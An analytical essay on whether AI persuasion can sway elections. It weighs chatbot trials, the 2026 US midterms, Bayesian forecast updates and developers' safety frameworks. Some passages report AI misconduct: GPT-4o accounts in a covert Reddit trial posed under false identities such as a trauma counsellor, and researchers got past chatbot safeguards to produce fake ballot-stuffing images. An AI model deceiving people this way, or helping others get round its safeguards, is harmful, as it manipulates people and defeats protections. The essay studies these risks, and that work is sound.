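Models can also avoid a task without openly refusing. When Dementaviciute and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to argue for false claims, it corrected the claim instead in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it did argue as instructed, it convinced another model 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. A very persuasive model can therefore score low because it has good safeguards, and anyone who got round them would have access to its persuasive ability.

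An AI developer, unlike a consultancy selling its power to persuade, can benefit from evidence that its product persuades poorly. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation, so a low score on a manipulation test is convenient for them. Reporting how often a model refuses separately from how often its attempts succeed would show whether it can't manipulate people or declines to.

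Simulated people are also easier to persuade than real ones. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests in which models argued with 8,913 people and, separately, with an LLM playing a voter. Claude Sonnet 4 moved people in the intended direction in 63.1 per cent of conversations and the simulated voter in 93.7 per cent.

The lab suggests that simulations could still be useful if researchers corrected for this, because the results followed a similar trend. But the similarity is only moderate, with a correlation of about 0.5 between the two rankings. Of the nine models with results for both, GPT-4o had the second-lowest success rate with people and the second-highest with the simulated voter. Researchers would therefore still badly misjudge some models if they subtracted a fixed amount from every score.

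The lab describes no control group for its tests with people, and it counted any movement in the intended direction as a success. If a quarter of people would have shifted their answer slightly in that direction anyway, a model with no effect would have a success rate of 25 per cent.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared models with people by using a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly credit replies that change it. They showed eight LLMs 3,016 pairs of replies, one reply at a time. Only one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind. The models judged between 54 and 59 per cent of the replies correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

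Some of the errors may come from the forum, since people can overlook a good reply or forget to credit it. But the models' judgments matched one another much more than they matched people's, so adding a second LLM to check the first could make a mistaken result look more reliable.

*Ψ-Bench (2026)* presents more favourable evidence for simulating people with LLMs. The researchers had LLMs simulate real participants from their profiles, then had the same AI persuader talk with both groups. Another LLM rated the persuader's performance on three measures, and the scores were close on all of them. On one, the persuader scored 7.85 with people and 7.50 with simulations. Because the scores rate the persuader's performance, they don't show that the people and the simulations changed their minds to the same extent.

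### Firms selling AI outreach in 2026

The firms that sold AI texting to campaigns in the 2026 midterms mostly described what their products did, not how many voters they persuaded. Aaron Sheeks, chief executive of the AI company Akillion, told NPR in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that campaigns could have "a trained AI employee" to answer voters' questions about subjects such as police reform and taxes. Convos and Vector Political gave figures such as numbers of clients, texts and replies, which don't measure persuasion either.

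Firms can also benefit from studies they didn't conduct. CBS News reported that early research suggested AI texting can work, and cited a journal study. Most published trials tested other chatbots on recruited participants, so a campaign would still need to test the product it was buying.

Suppose the group that texted 1.1 million Wisconsin voters had withheld its messages from half of them and had somehow learned how everyone voted. The margin of error on the difference between the two halves would have been about 0.19 percentage points, four times a generous estimate of the texts' effect (0.045 points). This test could have ruled out a large effect but would probably have missed a realistic one.

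Randomising only the people who replied would have worked better. The group could have given 5,000 of them a persuasive chatbot and another 5,000 a chatbot that answered questions neutrally. If all of them had then answered a survey, the margin of error would have been about 2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point effect. The group would have learned whether its conversations worked, and could have combined the measured effect with the reply rate to estimate the effect of the whole programme.

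### Dismissing good evidence

People who have learned to distrust sales claims can go too far and dismiss anyone who says something similar. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* calls the central claim of an open letter about AI, signed by many influential researchers, "nonsense", partly because technology companies use the term "AI" to market software that can't do what they say. The letter's claim may be wrong, but misleading advertisements for other products can't show that it is.

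A seller's boast is weak evidence that a persuasion product works, but it doesn't make the product less likely to work. Suppose one product in ten works, and sellers make bold claims for all the products that work and for 90 per cent of those that don't. Hearing a bold claim then raises the probability that a product works from 10 per cent to 11 per cent.

Cambridge Analytica's exaggeration is a good reason to doubt an AI company that offers no evidence for its claims, but a poor one to doubt a randomised trial, whose results don't depend on the seller's honesty. A trial can still have serious faults, but critics have to identify them by examining the trial itself.

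### Questions to ask about a claim

Whether a claim about persuasion deserves some confidence depends on the answers to a few questions. The table applies these questions to two examples. Cambridge Analytica executives claimed that their work let Trump win by 40,000 votes in three states. In the first trial by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points.

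| Question | Cambridge Analytica's claim | The chatbot trial |
|---|---|---|
| What did they measure? | Only who won | Participants' stated support for a policy |
| What did they compare it with? | Nothing | People who watched an unrelated video |
| How did they choose who received the message? | The campaign chose | At random |
| Did the effect last? | Unknown | About 5 points remained after five weeks |
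| Would people have received it in ordinary life? | Some did, but the number is unknown | Unknown, because the researchers recruited them |
| Could they have hidden a bad result? | Easily, in a private sales meeting | Less easily, because they had registered their plan |

The executives had no comparison, so their claim is not evidence that the company won any votes. The trial is good evidence that the chatbot changed what participants said about tuition fees and that part of the change lasted for weeks, but it is not evidence that a chatbot could swing an election by 13 points.

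## How far the precedent should move a forecast

People use Cambridge Analytica in two opposite arguments about AI, both of which depend on a premise that the company's history can't support. One argument is that the company promised mass persuasion and disappointed, so AI probably will too. The other is that it disappointed because it lacked tools that LLMs now supply, so the next attempt is likely to work.

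### The argument from past disappointments

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, has made the first argument in several essays. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, calls microtargeting the first meaningful case of the fear that digital technology would enable mass persuasion. Critics of Cambridge Analytica dismissed its campaigns at the time as "little more than marketing hype", and Simon thinks later research has largely proved them right. He sees the same myth returning with AI. His argument has four steps:

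1. Technologies credited with mass persuasion have disappointed before, as microtargeting did.
2. They disappointed because political views are hard to change, people distrust political messages, and attention is scarce.
3. These obstacles remain when an LLM writes the message or holds the conversation.
4. AI will therefore probably have only a limited effect on elections.

A list of past disappointments depends on who compiles it. Subliminal advertising belongs on the list. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary said he had sold more popcorn by flashing messages too briefly for cinema audiences to notice, but he later admitted that he had too little data to support the claim. Cable television should be left off because of its estimated effect on voting. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared American towns that had Fox News on cable by 2000 with towns that did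 not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Fox News used no psychological profiles, but many people chose to watch it for hours.

The second premise is well supported, though mostly by field experiments rather than by Cambridge Analytica. Once we know that campaign contact barely moves votes in American general elections, learning that one consultancy oversold its own version adds little.

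The third premise is right about attention but only partly right about stubborn opinions. Conversations with LLMs have changed people's views on contested policies, including among people who disagreed at the start. Simon accepts this and mentions studies in which chatbots weakened belief in conspiracy theories and eased concerns about HPV vaccination. By September 2026, Simon was calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult part.

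That is a change of emphasis from *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), in which Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier focused mainly on misinformation and argued that a larger supply would make little difference because demand for it was limited. Simon and Altay extended the argument to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). The version still consistent with the newer experiments is that the technology works on people who listen, but probably few people will.

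Simon's best reply to the claim that LLMs are different is that people will adapt to them. He expects people to avoid LLMs they dislike and discount what those LLMs tell them, as they already do with politicians and news outlets they distrust. Most experiments can't test this because participants used the chatbot only once and had little time to become suspicious of it.

### The argument from missing tools

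The opposite argument also has four steps, although people who make it usually leave out the third:

1. Cambridge Analytica fell short because it lacked accurate data about voters, enough people to write messages, and software that could argue with anyone.
2. LLMs supply all of these.
3. Nothing else important stood in the way.
4. AI persuasion will therefore probably succeed where the company did not.

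The first premise is a guess, because no one measured how far the company's advertising fell short or established why. The guess is reasonable, since the company's predictions of personality were probably weak and it had nothing like a chatbot. The second premise is mostly true of writing and conversation and partly true of data.

On the second premise, Tal Feldman and Aneesh Pappu estimated in *The era of AI persuasion in elections is about to begin* (MIT Technology Review, December 2025) that generating conversational messages for every registered voter in America would cost less than $1 million. That is roughly half a cent for each of about 174 million voters. But the estimate covers only the LLM's side of the conversation. At the lowest price Chen and colleagues found for getting someone to take part, $2.39, the same conversations would cost about $416 million, even if every voter agreed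 to have one.

Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, makes a stronger case because the method he describes doesn't need personal data. He expects influence to come from large volumes of plausible, factual-sounding claims, and gives the example of a local candidate whose chatbot talks to voters about housing. When a voter turns out to care more about schools than transport, the chatbot changes its argument. One laptop could run all of this. His account roughly matches the experiments, in which conversations full of facts persuaded people and personal information added little. But his example assumes that the voter has already replied to the chatbot.

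The third premise is the weakest. Working America's canvassers could hold conversations and answer objections, which Cambridge Analytica could not, yet their average effect late in the 2016 general election was about zero. An LLM would face the same kind of voters, who already know the candidates and can use party affiliation to choose between them.

Supporters of the second argument can reply that many people now start conversations with chatbots themselves, which nobody did with Cambridge Analytica. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users said they did so to search for information. That is roughly one adult in five, though the figure covers all kinds of information, not only political information.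 McQue also reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and given wrong facts about voting.

Campaigns are trying to influence chatbots' answers. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, which helps progressive candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system for this purpose, which may bias the claim, and controlling an answer is not the same as controlling a vote. But if Haines is even partly right, campaigns can reach some voters through chatbots without having to recruit those voters.

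Some evidence also suggests that LLMs can persuade people who aren't paid to listen. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert trial in which researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Its accounts did better than about 98 per cent of human users. In OpenAI's test, where contractors rated written arguments, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile.

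Some of the accounts used false identities, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and these invented experiences may partly explain their success. The people they persuaded had also asked for counter-arguments, which few voters do. The trial is therefore evidence that LLMs persuade people outside paid studies, but weaker evidence that they can get people to listen.

### The precedent as evidence

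Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. It multiplies the odds that the forecast is right by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the forecast were right than if it were wrong. Evidence that is almost equally likely either way hardly changes the odds.

Suppose someone is forecasting whether, by 2030, AI persuasion will shift the margin in at least one major national election by 2 percentage points or more. Before considering Cambridge Analytica, they give this a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). The probabilities here and below are illustrations, not estimates from data.

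The new evidence is that a company selling data-driven persuasion exaggerated what it could do. Sellers have reason to exaggerate whether or not a later technology turns out to be powerful. If voters were easy to move with the right tools, the company might have had real successes to advertise, so exaggeration is slightly less likely in that world. Say it is 80 per cent likely if the forecast is right and 90 per cent likely if it is wrong:

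new odds = 0.25 × (0.8 ÷ 0.9) = 0.222

new probability = 0.222 ÷ (1 + 0.222) = 18 per cent

The precedent lowers the forecast by only 2 points. For someone who began at 50 per cent, it would lower it to 47.

More precedents would move the forecast further if they were independent. Five companies or technologies, each with the same weight as Cambridge Analytica, would reduce it from 20 to 12 per cent. But stories about persuasive technology tend to share causes, such as eager sellers and journalists who repeat their claims, so five of them should lower the forecast much less than five independent precedents would.

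A direct test can change the forecast far more than the precedent does. Suppose researchers test AI persuasion on voters during a real campaign and find very little effect, and that this result is three times as likely if the forecast is wrong. The odds then fall from 0.25 to 0.083, which lowers the forecast from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion comes closest to such a test. It may not justify moving the forecast by a factor of three, though, because it tested restrained hints about one policy, while the forecast covers every way an LLM might influence an election. It is stronger evidence against the specific fear that a chatbot could change people's politics through passing remarks.

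Supporters of the second argument can't use Cambridge Analytica to raise the forecast either. The company's lack of good tools makes the precedent weaker evidence against powerful AI persuasion, but that doesn't make it evidence that AI persuasion will be powerful. To raise the forecast, they would need to show that the company's exaggeration was more likely in a world where LLMs prove powerful than in one where they don't.

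### Improving one step at a time

The earlier example of a campaign's chatbot shows why better tools may change so little. In an electorate of one million, a chatbot that talked with 1 per cent of voters got 40 people to change their vote. Changing the margin by 2 points would take 10,000 such switches. The next table shows the effect of improving that campaign, first in one way at a time and then in several ways together.

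| Change to the campaign | People who switch |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| The LLM costs nothing to run, and the savings pay for more conversations | 41 |
| The chatbot has personal data about each voter | 42 |
| The chatbot is the most persuasive one possible in the Science experiments | 64 |
| That chatbot, reaching 30% of voters | 1,908 |
| The same, with each lasting point of opinion change adding 0.7 points of support instead of 0.2 | 6,678 |
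| The same, with no effective opposition | 13,356 |

The total is a product, so doubling any step doubles it, but some steps have more room to improve than others. Running the LLM is already such a small part of the cost that making it free adds one vote, and personal data adds two votes. Reach starts at 1 per cent of the electorate, so it could rise thirtyfold and still leave out most voters.

Improving one step can also make another worse. An advertisement that moves opinion by 1 point and reaches half of voters has an average effect of 0.5 points across all voters. A conversation that moves opinion by 10 points but reaches only 1 per cent of voters has an average effect of 0.1 points, so a campaign that switched from the advertisement to the conversation would reduce its total effect.

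The total would rise sharply only if a large share of voters discussed the election at length with chatbots that favoured the same side, those discussions affected their choice of candidate as well as their views on policy, and the other side could not respond. A company that slanted a very popular chatbot could bring about several of these conditions at once. An ordinary campaign would find it much harder, and Olejnik expects every side to have roughly equal access to the technology. He still thinks AI may decide close contests if some campaigns use it better than others, though many other things could decide them too.

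### Forecasts about 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he worried about AI's ability to manipulate and persuade people one to one, with a presidential election due the next year. That October he predicted in a post that AI would surpass humans at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, which he said might lead to "very strange outcomes" (quoted in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the following two years, partly because of AI.

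The elections of 2024 did not go as these warnings suggested. In December 2024, Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers see only some of what people post. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute also found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but they said this was mainly because there was too little data on how such content affected voters.

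Foreign governments' early attempts did badly too. In 2024, OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five. As Tadepalli notes, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

On this record, Simon, Altay and Mercier made the better forecast in 2023. But most of the warnings that failed were about fake images, voices and news stories. Few campaigns in 2024 offered voters a conversation with an LLM, so the year provides little evidence about whether such conversations would work. It does show that people can go badly wrong when they predict a technology's effect on an election from what it can produce, as many also did with Cambridge Analytica.

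Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion has held up better. By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had used data from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people to show that LLMs could out-argue expert humans in typed conversations. The strange outcomes that Altman said might follow have not yet appeared in elections.

Fakes were still a large part of the warnings before the 2026 midterms. In an extract published by Political Wire as *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), Toluse Olorunnipa of The Atlantic described researchers who tested chatbots' safeguards and got realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Such a picture could do harm, but the ability to make one does not show how many voters would see or believe it.

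### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. In early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave a higher spending total. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that trackers had found only about $60,000 in 2024.

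Even the $187 million for AI advertisements was less than 3 per cent of total advertising for the election cycle, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put at more than $7 billion by late October. The true share may be higher, because trackers can miss advertisements that don't mention AI. Rogelberg reported that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

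According to Deck, groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90 per cent of the AI advertisements, and the Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often impersonated in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. The advertisements may still have had a small effect, since a party can lose votes for many reasons while its advertisements win some back.

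Tadepalli uses the midterms to argue that the persuasion seen in experiments has failed to appear in the world. He makes three points about the campaign:

- Campaigns themselves acknowledged that their AI advertisements had not been very effective.
- In one campaign that texted voters with AI chatbots, only 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.
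- If AI advertising had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The second point is the most useful because it explains what went wrong. On those figures, between 0.17 and 0.34 per cent of the targeted voters had a long exchange with the chatbot. CBS News reported that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, so the limit was the number of voters willing to talk.

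The argument from the polls is much weaker. Polls can miss for many reasons, and a poll taken a week before the election would already include anyone AI advertisements had persuaded by then. The advertisements were also mostly one-way messages, whereas in the experiments LLMs were most persuasive in conversation. Ace Parsi's campaign and Defend Our Courts did use conversational AI in 2026, and both were on the Democratic or liberal side. Tadepalli's reasoning would therefore wrongly imply that the Democrats' better-than-expected results are evidence that chatbots work, when too few people talked to the chatbots to produce a four-point difference.

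Tadepalli explains the gap by calling the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", in which people have volunteered their attention and may not hold their views very strongly. Linch also gives more weight to impressions of the real world than to experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional. But a lack of visible effects is poor evidence about ability, because even a very persuasive speaker changes no minds if nobody is listening. The midterms are better evidence of how much persuasion happened than of what LLMs can do when people listen.

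### Whether anyone would notice

Tadepalli's argument depends on an effect being visible if it existed, but an effect of realistic size would have been too small to see. Suppose everyone who replied to the chatbot, 1.7 per cent of those it texted, became 5 percentage points more likely to support the candidate. Support among all the targeted voters would rise by only 0.085 points, which could not be detected in polls that were off by about four points.

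Much larger effects could also escape notice. Suppose campaigns used AI persuasion in 15 of 30 close races, and final polls typically miss the margin by 4 points in either direction. If someone compared how far the results in each group differed from the polls, chance alone would make the difference between the groups uncertain by about 3 points either way (2 × 4 × √(2 ÷ 15) = 2.9). Even a 2-point effect in all 15 races could therefore look like ordinary polling error. Campaigns also choose where to use new methods, which would make the comparison even less reliable.

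Covert operations are harder to judge. Olejnik wrote in January 2026 that he knew of no government agency or platform that systematically identified large influence operations using AI. The failed operations in OpenAI's reports are ones that OpenAI caught. A more careful group could run an open-weight model on its own computers, and OpenAI would have no record of it.

But hiding who is behind an operation is easier than hiding how many people it reaches. To move the margin by 2 points, a campaign has to switch the vote of one voter in a hundred, and on any plausible estimate it would have to reach far more people than that. Posts, advertisements or chatbots that reached so many people would probably attract attention, even if no one knew who was behind them or could measure their effect. A chatbot that people already use is an exception, because its owner could change its answers without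 having to find a new audience.

The lack of visible persuasion in 2024 and 2026 is fairly good evidence against very large effects from advertisements and texting, but almost no evidence against small ones. It also has limited bearing on a forecast for 2030, because campaigns have only just begun to use these methods.

### Combining the evidence

The next table applies Bayes' rule to four pieces of evidence, starting from the same 20 per cent chance of a 2-point shift by 2030. The probabilities are again illustrative.

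| Evidence | How likely if the forecast is right | How likely if it is wrong | Forecast after this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica exaggerated | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| LLMs out-persuade expert humans in experiments | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| No visible effect in the 2026 midterms | 75% | 95% | 16% |
| A strong field experiment finds little effect | 30% | 90% | 8% |

Together, the four pieces of evidence reduce the forecast to about 8 per cent. Without Cambridge Analytica, the result is 9 per cent. The calculation treats the four as independent, but the midterms and the field experiment may both reflect how hard it is to reach people. If so, it counts the same obstacle twice, and the final figure is too low.

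Readers who put in their own numbers may get quite different results. If the field experiment's result were only 1.5 times as likely when effects are small as when they are large, the combined forecast would be about 15 per cent. Reasonable changes to the first row would matter much less, because a political consultancy might well exaggerate in either case.

For a less demanding forecast, such as an LLM winning a few hundred votes in a local race, the same method gives much more weight to the experiments and much less to the lack of any visible effect on national results.

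### Official judgements of the risk

AI companies and official bodies disagree about how to treat persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, listed persuasion among the dangerous abilities the company would track in its models, alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through rules on how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

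The revised framework focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot could change enough votes to decide an election without clearly meeting that definition, so the decision is not a finding that LLMs can't persuade people.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm. An average shift of several points in a survey would not meet that threshold, but the company thought the possibility of such misuse serious enough to test for.

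The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models. Developers who sign it must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, whatever they conclude about its size. The other three risks they must always assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control over AI, and cyberattacks.

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is closer to a judgement of the evidence. It concluded that in experiments, AI-generated content could change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content, and that people had used AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely. The conclusion about experiments now looks cautious given the results Hackenburg and colleagues published in June, while the midterms gave little reason to revise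 the one about real-world use.

These documents had other purposes, and none estimates the chance that AI will decide an election. It can make sense for a developer to test for dangerous persuasion even if the chance of a large electoral effect is only 8 per cent, because testing costs little compared with the possible harm. But the tests mostly measure how well a model can persuade someone who is already talking to it. To judge the risk to elections, a regulator would also need to know how many voters discuss politics with each chatbot and whether its answers favour one side. The companies that run the chatbots hold most of that information.
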